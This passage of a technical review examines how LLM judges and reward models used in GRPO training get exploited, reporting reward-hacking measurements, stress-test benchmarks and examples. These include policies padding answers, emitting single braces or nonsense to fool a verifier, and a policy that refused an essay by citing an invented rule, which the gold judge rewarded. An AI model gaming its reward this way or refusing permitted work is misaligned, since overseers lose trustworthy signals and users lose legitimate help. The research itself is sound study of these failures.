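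Shared biases are harder to rule out, because the same three models supplied the reference verdicts and the final grades. If all three favour a certain style, a training judge with the same preference will agree closely with the reference verdicts and seem to produce a better policy. The choice of grader changed the results in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base with several judges that each read the rubric and gave one overall rating. When GPT-4o-mini graded the results on HealthBench, the policies trained with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 all scored about 34%. When GLM-5.3-Flash graded the same responses, the scores were 28.5%, 30.8% and 33.2%, respectively. The two policies trained with OpenAI judges lost the most when the grader came from a different family.

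### Lower accuracy and better policies

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared training with the same judge model when it marked each criterion true or false and when it rated from 0 to 10 how well the response met the criterion. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-OSS-20B or the weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies on two test sets in each field.

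Zhang and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on responses saved from training, using verdicts from three stronger models as the reference. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and field, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings were more accurate in three of four combinations but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

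The gains with GPT-OSS-20B were small, averaging about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only three of the seven improvements were larger than the standard deviation across repeated runs. The eight comparisons are not independent, because they come from four pairs of training set-ups, each tested twice. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7B policy with a 7B judge, ratings did better on three of four test sets.

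The two accuracy figures also measure different things. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating loses accuracy in proportion to its distance from the reference rating. A judge that gives 7 to every response the reference judges rate 10, and 2 to every response they rate 5, has an accuracy of 70%, but it still ranks the responses correctly. The lower accuracy of ratings therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judge was worse at telling good responses from bad ones.

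### Ties within a group

Zhang and colleagues attribute the better policies to fewer ties. A GRPO group with identical rewards provides no learning signal, and partial ties also lose information. In their example of a partial tie, six of the eight responses in a group receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0.

Six of the eight responses have a reward of 0.8, so 15 of the 28 pairs, or 54%, are ties. The rewards have a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation of 0.263, so each tied response has an advantage of +0.47, the seventh has −0.28 and the last has −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the last response but does not learn which of the six is best. If finer ratings spread those six rewards evenly from 0.75 to 0.85, their advantages would range from +0.28 to +0.66.

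When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts, 29% to 35% of pairs were tied, and all rewards were identical in 4% to 6% of groups. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every set-up, including those with the weaker judge. This fits Razin and colleagues' result that low reward variance slows learning.

But ties can't be the whole explanation, because some changes to the judge's output increased ties without noticeably worsening the policy. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B for true-or-false verdicts with no explanation, the share of tied pairs for Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions rose from 35% to 69%, and 39% of groups had identical rewards. The policy's two medical scores hardly changed. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, asking for the verdict before the explanation instead of after it increased ties in all four combinations but produced better policies in all eight comparisons.

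*OceanCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write ocean engineering simulations, gives clearer evidence that finer rewards can help. Its rewards come from automatic checks rather than a language model judge. Replacing a pass-or-fail reward with a four-level one raised the share of groups with a learning signal from 27% to 32%, and the success rate from 46.5% to 51.4%. The pass-or-fail reward had not improved on the starting policy.

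But finer scales can also make training worse. *CoRPO* (2025) compared a four-point scale with one running from 0 to 10, and the four-point scale raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If seven responses receive 0.80 and one receives 0.81, the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +2.6, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that, for a reward based on the votes of 40 people, this division can give a single vote as much influence as all 40.

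Small differences like these are often noise. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that when a judge repeatedly graded the same response on the same criterion, two verdicts agreed about 95% of the time. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average. If verdicts vary independently, at least one verdict would differ about a third of the time when a response is graded twice with such a rubric. Two equally good responses can therefore receive different rewards by chance, and GRPO will treat one as better. Breaking ties helps only if the judge's finer distinctions reflect real differences in quality.

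### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Agreement on individual criteria does not account for two steps between the judge's verdicts and the policy's update. The reward first combines the verdicts according to their weights, and GRPO then compares it with the rewards for the other responses to the same prompt. Plesner and colleagues similarly point out that F1 does not account for the weights or the relative advantages.

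Suppose eight responses to the bicarbonate question all recommend the full dose and deserve the same reward. A judge grades each one on seven criteria, giving 56 verdicts in total. If the judge's only mistakes are accepting the safe-dose criterion for all eight responses, its accuracy is 86%, but every reward rises by 0.23, so every advantage stays at zero. If another judge's only mistake is accepting that criterion for one response, its accuracy is 98%, but that response now has an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven have −0.4, so training makes a wrong answer more likely.

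The first judge's error would start to matter if the policy began to recommend the safe dose in some responses. Both doses would then earn full credit, so the policy would have no incentive to prefer the safe one. The effect of an error depends on which responses the policy currently produces, so agreement on a fixed set of responses can't capture it.

*QUBRIC* (2026) finds that judges differ systematically in how lenient they are, and that switching to a smaller 32-billion-parameter judge left policy quality essentially unchanged. GRPO removes the part of a judge's leniency that raises all the rewards in a group equally. A better test would compare the advantages that two judges assign within each group of the policy's own responses, but neither Plesner and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report this comparison.

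Neither study measures how far policies exploited their judges during training. Plesner and colleagues saw responses to the financial and legal tasks grow from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000 under every judge, but they could not tell whether the extra length was useful detail or padding that earned reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates such exploitation directly.

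## Judge accuracy and the extent of reward hacking

A more accurate judge should reduce reward hacking because it makes fewer mistakes for a policy to exploit. Experiments mostly support this when the judge is a language model used without fine-tuning. The evidence is more mixed for fine-tuned judges, because fine-tuning can raise a judge's accuracy without making it harder to exploit.

### A weak and a strong rubric judge

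In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with rubric scores as the reward. In each field they ran the same training twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training.

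On the untrained policy's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority verdicts on 92.1% of criteria in both fields, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were marking unmet criteria as met, which it did for 10.3% of all criteria in medicine. Because the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, these mistakes made up roughly a third of the criteria GPT-4o-mini marked as met, a much higher error rate than 83% agreement might suggest.

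To track such mistakes during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts per field. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. They define:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8, the rate is 40%.

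| Field | Training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

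The exploitation rate can rise because the policy is finding more errors, or because real improvements are running out and errors make up more of the new credits. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stalled, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. But GPT-4o-mini also gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B across both fields.

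The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the stronger judge made them less often. Both credited responses that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the response never stated, and accepted the right general topic in place of the specific point.

The difference also affected the quality of the policy, as measured by HealthBench scores graded by GPT-4.1. The untrained policy scored 0.214 on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say this decline erased 25% of the gain, but the scores they list give 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. Training with the more accurate judge therefore produced a better policy at its peak and a smaller decline afterwards.

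The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel members, which scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. When GPT-OSS-120B disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong, so some of the exploitation recorded under GPT-OSS-120B may not be real. The experiment also has only two judges and one run per setting.

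### Hacking the rubric instead of the judge

Even with the stronger judge, the policy gained reward in ways that made its responses worse. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the untrained policy with the final medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it did not.

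After training, the panel's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The rubrics help explain these changes, because about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

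Benchmark accuracy measures whether a judge applies the rubric correctly, so it can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover. Even a perfect judge would reward a long response that met many criteria but contained false claims the rubric didn't mention. A better judge did reduce the drop in overall rating, though. In the four runs Mahmoud and colleagues compared, the rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B in medicine, and by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively, in science.

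The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the effect, because the panel had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Human raters did not make this comparison. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested a wider range of judges on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. The study trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in 12 policy-judge pairings. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the reference answer. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. Each pairing was run two to four times, for at least 150 steps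 per run, using GRPO with no KL penalty.

Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC on the policy's own answers. These conditions favor a static test because the answers come from the policy that will be trained and address the same kind of problem.

To measure hacking, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The fooled fraction measures how far the false-positive rate at this threshold rises:

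fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, Qwen2.5-3B initially accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers and later accepted about 86%, so its fooled fraction was about 0.81. The plateau in the table below is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. Accuracy is measured on 200 held-out problems, with the policy always choosing its most likely next token.

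| Judge | Policy size | AUC before training | Plateau | Accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.41 | 0.61 to 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 0.33 to 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 0.33 to 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.59 |
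| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 0.33 to 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 0.33 to 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 0.33 to 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.98 | 0.61 to 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.80 | 0.61 to 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.97 | 0.61 to 0.43 |

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower plateau (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Policies trained with these judges also tended to lose less accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.75 between AUC and the change in accuracy.

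Much of the correlation between AUC and the plateau depends on Qwen2.5-7B, and it weakens to about −0.45 without that judge's two pairings. Judges with nearly the same AUC also sometimes had quite different plateaus. With the smaller policy, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had AUCs of 0.844 and 0.842, but plateaus of 0.82 and 0.67. With the larger policy, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-3B both had an AUC of about 0.70, but plateaus of 0.98 and 0.80. The 95% interval is calculated as if the 12 pairings were independent, but they share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger.

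AUC was less informative about how soon hacking began. Its correlation with the step at which the fooled fraction passed 0.3 was 0.51, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.92. Wang also tested the idea that hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. In one planned comparison, the fooled fraction passed 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner in the pairing with the larger ability gap, contrary to this idea. A blind test of other possible predictors was inconclusive.

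The policies mostly exploited the judges with ordinary wrong answers rather than strange text. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy works out all three numbers correctly but adds them to get 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepts the answer. Because such answers resemble normal attempts, a quick look at the training outputs might not reveal the problem.

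No pairing raised average held-out accuracy by more than 0.04 at any checkpoint. To find out whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, accuracy rose by 0.054 for the larger policy (interval 0.013 to 0.096) and by 0.022 for the smaller one (interval −0.015 to 0.059). The training method could therefore improve the larger policy, and the judge rewards held it back. The smaller policy might not have improved in 150 steps with any reward. Since the policies hardly improved with any judge, this study can't show whether AUC predicts a policy's peak accuracy.

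Accuracy on the training samples was also misleading, because it rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. After 50 steps with Qwen2.5-3B, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems had risen 23 percentage points for random samples but only 3.5 points for its most likely answers. Training had mainly made the random samples more like the answers that were already most likely.

### More optimization than best-of-16

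For two of these pairings, Wang also estimated how far the policy had moved from its starting point when the fooled fraction passed 0.3. For the smaller policy with Qwen2.5-3B, the KL divergence was 5.0 to 7.3 nats per response. For the larger policy with Qwen2.5-7B, it was 13.5 to 15.8 nats in the two runs with suitable data. Best-of-16, which Malik and colleagues used to validate RewardBench 2, reaches only about 1.8 nats. Best-of-N would need about 400 samples to reach 5 nats and about 20 million to reach 15.8.

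These figures are only roughly comparable. Best-of-N only selects for a higher score, while GRPO also changes the policy in ways that may not affect the reward. In several of Wang's pairings, the policy stopped using the required answer format, which adds to the KL divergence. A GRPO policy at 5 nats may therefore have been selected for reward less strongly than under best-of-400. But these policies had still moved much further than best-of-16 would take them, so a judge that performs well in a best-of-16 test could still fail in training.

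### A fine-tuned verifier that failed in training

Wang limits the AUC result to judges that have not been fine-tuned for judging. One reason is an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned verifier scored higher on a static test but failed in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers that compare a policy's final answer with a reference answer. On their mathematics datasets, a rule-based program almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 5% to 12% of a strong model's correct answers, often because their form differed from the reference. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model check the answers the program rejected. Here the language model can only add rewards, so its false positives matter most.

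They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as a verifier, using about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. They then used several verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two mathematics datasets, DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1, and on science questions. The mathematics scores below are averages over six tests, and the science scores are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Precision and recall are for mathematics answers that the program rejected. A dash means no result is available.

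| Verifier | Precision | Recall | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science | Reward hacking detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 | no |
| Program + base model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – | no |
| Program + fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 | in all three |
| Program + general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 | no |

On DeepscaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier matched GPT-4o's assessment until about step 450. The reward then jumped, while GPT-4o's assessment fell steeply and the policy's test accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of nonsense. The table reports each run's best checkpoint score, so the 55.6 for this run does not reflect the collapse.

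The most accurate verifier in the table, general-verifier, showed no signs of hacking and produced the best policy on two of the three datasets. It is also a fine-tuned model, from another research group, so fine-tuning does not always make a verifier easy to exploit. The only result that contradicts a ranking by accuracy is that the fine-tuned DeepSeek model did worse than its less accurate base model.

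That contrast is weaker than it first appears because Huang and colleagues trained with the base model only on DeepscaleR, which leaves just two runs to compare directly. The two verifiers were also very close in accuracy once combined with the program, so a static test gave little reason to expect such different results. On DeepscaleR answers, precision was 98.6% with the base model and 98.3% with the fine-tuned one, and recall was 96.8% and 97.3%.

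Huang and colleagues then tried to fool the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. Empty symbols fooled the base model 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned model 29.5%. Opening phrases that asserted the answer was correct fooled the base model 21.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model 35.0%. But nonsense text, one of the tricks the policy had used against the fine-tuned model, fooled the base model more often (20.8% versus 10.6%). The base model was therefore vulnerable to both tricks that the policy had used against the fine-tuned model.

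Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the base model, but this is not very convincing, because writing a single brace takes no skill. Chance may have played a part, since GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines whether such exploits can be predicted before training. The prompts may also have mattered. The prompt for untrained verifiers included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings, while the prompt for trained verifiers included the original question but not this instruction.

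General-verifier had serious weaknesses that the policy did not exploit. Fake explanations fooled it 28.5% of the time. They fooled xVerify-3B, another trained verifier, only 1.1% of the time, even though xVerify-3B had the same precision (0.90) and a lower recall (0.78). When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. They think xVerify-3B is more robust because it gives a verdict without reasoning first, so an answer can't steer its reasoning.

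### Judges that share the gold judge's weaknesses

Judges that give a verdict without reasoning are not always safer than those that reason first, especially when there is no reference answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-OSS-120B gave to responses to general requests. GPT-OSS-120B was also the gold judge for the trained policies. Some Qwen3 judges gave a score directly and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning before reinforcement learning, but some had reinforcement learning alone.

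The table gives agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | fell during training |
| 14B, direct score with rubrics | 89.7 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | stayed low or fell |
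| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

Agreement did not distinguish judges that led to high gold scores from those that led to low ones. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but policies trained with it gained reward without scoring well with the gold judge. Among judges that gave a direct score, larger ones generally delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak gold score, but none prevented it. KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent reward hacking with the 14B judge either.

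The high gold scores did not indicate better responses. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about habits, one Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, cited a made-up rule against writing essays, and added a note praising the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave this response the top score of 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 of the policy's responses and found the same strategy in all of them. The gold judge already had instructions to look for text designed to win a high score, and more specific warnings did not help.

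The strategy also worked on a different judge in a public benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 chose this policy's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. From the scores alone, Liu and colleagues could have concluded that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking.

The exploit worked on both the training judge and the gold judge, an example of the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models. Training the judge on the gold judge's reasoning probably made their errors overlap more. Judges trained by reinforcement learning alone had similar agreement with the gold judge, but policies trained with them did not find responses that the gold judge also scored highly.

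This result also makes Mahmoud and colleagues' findings less reassuring, because their strong judge was also GPT-OSS-120B. Their runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, while the gold scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment began to rise rapidly only after 700 to 1,000, so the exploitation rate might not have stayed flat in a longer run. But a refusal would earn little reward from a rubric that lists specific medical facts, so a policy would probably need a different exploit.

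### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Accuracy weights accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one equally, but the two errors affect training differently. In Huang and colleagues' science experiment, the rule-based program rejected 53% of the correct answers in the static test but accepted very few wrong ones. The policy still improved from 36.4 to 41.4 on GPQA-Diamond. When the fine-tuned verifier rechecked the answers the program had rejected, the policy's best score was 35.9, slightly below its starting score.

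A policy can raise its reward by producing more of the responses that a judge wrongly accepts. It can't exploit wrong rejections this way, but they limit how much it can learn because they withhold reward from good responses. Suppose two judges each make 100 mistakes on 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, so both are 90% accurate. If one judge's mistakes are all wrong rejections, it rewards no wrong answers, while a judge whose mistakes are all wrong acceptances gives full reward to a fifth of them, and training can make those answers more common.

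A very strict judge also has drawbacks. General-verifier recovered many of the correct answers that the program had rejected, and the policy trained with it scored 45.0 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 41.4 for the policy trained with the program alone. A policy may also learn to avoid answers that its judge rates as doubtful. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes policies that refuse to give correct answers they could produce for this reason. Using several judges did not solve the problem when all of them rated the same kind of answer as doubtful.

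For unmodified judges, a large difference in accuracy is still informative, particularly when a team measures it on the policy's own responses. In Wang's experiment, every judge with an AUC below 0.77 had a plateau of at least 0.80, while the two pairings above 0.87 had plateaus of about 0.4. For AUCs between 0.80 and 0.85, plateaus ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, so small differences in AUC were little help in identifying the safer judge. Even Qwen2.5-7B, the best judge in the study, eventually accepted about half of the policies' wrong answers.

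## Stress tests with altered and adversarial answers

Ordinary benchmarks contain few answers designed to fool a reward model. Stress tests add such answers but keep the reward model and the test set fixed, so they take little more compute to run than an accuracy benchmark. They may rewrite answers without changing their meaning, set one correct answer against many wrong ones, or pair a good answer with a subtly flawed copy. If optimization exploits the same flaws, stress-test scores should predict training outcomes better than accuracy on ordinary benchmarks does.

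### Rewrites that keep the meaning

*reWordBench*, by Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), alters RewardBench items with 28 transformations that should not change which response is better. Some follow templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise through paraphrases, typos or translation into Spanish and back. Transformations in a third group each target one subject, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

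In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong response puts it under a Markdown heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Such a model may have learned partly to reward the box, which a policy trained against it can add to a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and three judges on transformed items. Accuracy fell for all of them, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

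To see whether robustness improves a policy's output, they trained two reward models on the same human ratings. One had an extra term in its loss that penalized any difference between the scores of a response y and its paraphrase y′:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here x is the prompt and s is the human rating. The two reward models had the following accuracies:

| RewardBench category | Standard, original items | Paraphrase-trained, original items | Standard, transformed items | Paraphrase-trained, transformed items |
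|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher on the original items in every category, but the paraphrase-trained model scores higher on the transformed items in three of the four. Wu and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a policy on the responses it picked. In both cases a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model, which won up to 59% of comparisons. Accuracy on the transformed items therefore predicted which reward model would work better, and accuracy on the original RewardBench items did not. But the experiment compared only one pair of reward models, best-of-64 sampling reaches a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats from the initial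 policy, and the judge model also wrote the training paraphrases.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to compare ordinary reward models with ones trained to resist adversarial inputs. Policies trained with the resistant models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token, and a language model judge tended to prefer their responses. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference further. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) found that a more robust reward model produced policies of similar or slightly better quality under PPO and DPO. Robustness seems to help a little, but neither result shows that a team could rank reward models by their robustness scores.

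Stability under rewriting can't replace accuracy, because a reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly stable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found some vision-language reward models that were accurate on average but whose verdicts changed when the instruction was reworded, and others that were stable but consistently wrong.

### One correct solution against nine wrong ones

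RewardBench's mathematics items pair a human solution with a wrong one from a GPT-4 model that had no preference training. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model that gives shorter text higher scores can reach high accuracy without detecting mathematical errors.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* to remove this shortcut. It uses the same 500 problems, but GPT-4 rewrites the human solution step by step, and various language models supply nine wrong solutions for each. The correct solution must outscore all nine, so random guessing would be correct on 10% of problems.

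In their 2025 follow-up, Kim and colleagues compared this design with others on 14 public reward models. They measured overoptimization by fitting Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve to the proxy reward and to the gold reward, which here is the share of correct answers, for N up to 1,024:

γ = area between the two curves / area under the gold curve

A larger γ means a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. The table lists seven of the reward models, with γ and PPO results for the policy MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Two of the seven are process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution.

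| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | Rewritten solution against one wrong | Rewritten solution against nine wrong | γ | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 88.9% | 59.4% | 0.46 | 30.2% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9% | 86.1% | 55.1% | 0.42 | 29.4% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 75.1% | 37.3% | 0.60 | 29.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 67.5% | 20.5% | 0.78 | 27.2% |
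| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 97.8% | 68.9% | 20.1% | 0.75 | 28.8% |
| Beaver-7B-v2.0 | 60.4% | 48.0% | 7.2% | 0.97 | 26.8% |
| Oasst-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1% | 50.6% | 7.0% | 0.99 | 26.0% |

The Oasst model gets 95.1% of the RewardBench pairs right, but does no better than guessing when the correct solution is also machine-written. Across all 14 reward models, RewardBench accuracy explained 3% of the variation in γ (r² = 0.03), while accuracy against nine wrong solutions explained 94%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the figures were 1% and 80%.

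Most of this improvement came from better-matched pairs. Comparing a rewritten solution with a single wrong one from a randomly chosen model already gave an r² of 0.82 for the Mistral policy and 0.60 for the Llama policy. Variety among the wrong solutions also mattered. Using three wrong solutions from different models gave 0.92 and 0.74, but using one wrong solution in three styles gave only 0.21 and 0.07. *RM-Bench* also varies style this way, but it reports that higher scores on its benchmark went with better best-of-N results in code and mathematics.

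These correlations make RewardMATH look somewhat better than it should, because its task, like that of RMB's lists, resembles best-of-N, and Kim and colleagues measured γ on the same 500 problems. PPO is a harder test. In their published scores, RewardMATH accuracy, measured against nine wrong solutions, correlates with the PPO result at about 0.82 for both policies. RewardBench accuracy correlates with it at about 0.06 for the Mistral policy and 0.50 for the Llama policy. RewardMATH's advantage with the Llama policy comes from the Oasst model alone. Without that model, the correlations are about 0.81 for RewardMATH and 0.86 for RewardBench.

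The PPO results are also close together, ranging from 26.0% to 30.2% for the Mistral policy, and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. RewardMATH is good evidence about the proxy-gold gap under best-of-N and moderate evidence about the policy PPO produces. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the benchmark predicts specific exploits in reinforcement learning.

Using many wrong answers also shows that some judges fail to distinguish between solutions, which tests with single pairs can miss. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave all ten solutions the same rating. GRPO would learn nothing from these identical ratings.

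### A good answer and its flawed copy

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs covering 13 ways of making a bad answer look good. For 784 pairs in law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, such as an unsupported citation, a missing step in the reasoning or a deleted caveat. The rewrites kept the original structure and averaged 1% longer, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the results. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench.

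Liu and colleagues tested eight scalar reward models on 967 held-out pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model preferred the good answer, along with its accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Parameters | All patterns | Weakest pattern | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |
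| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | 62.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | 53.0% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | 59.6% |
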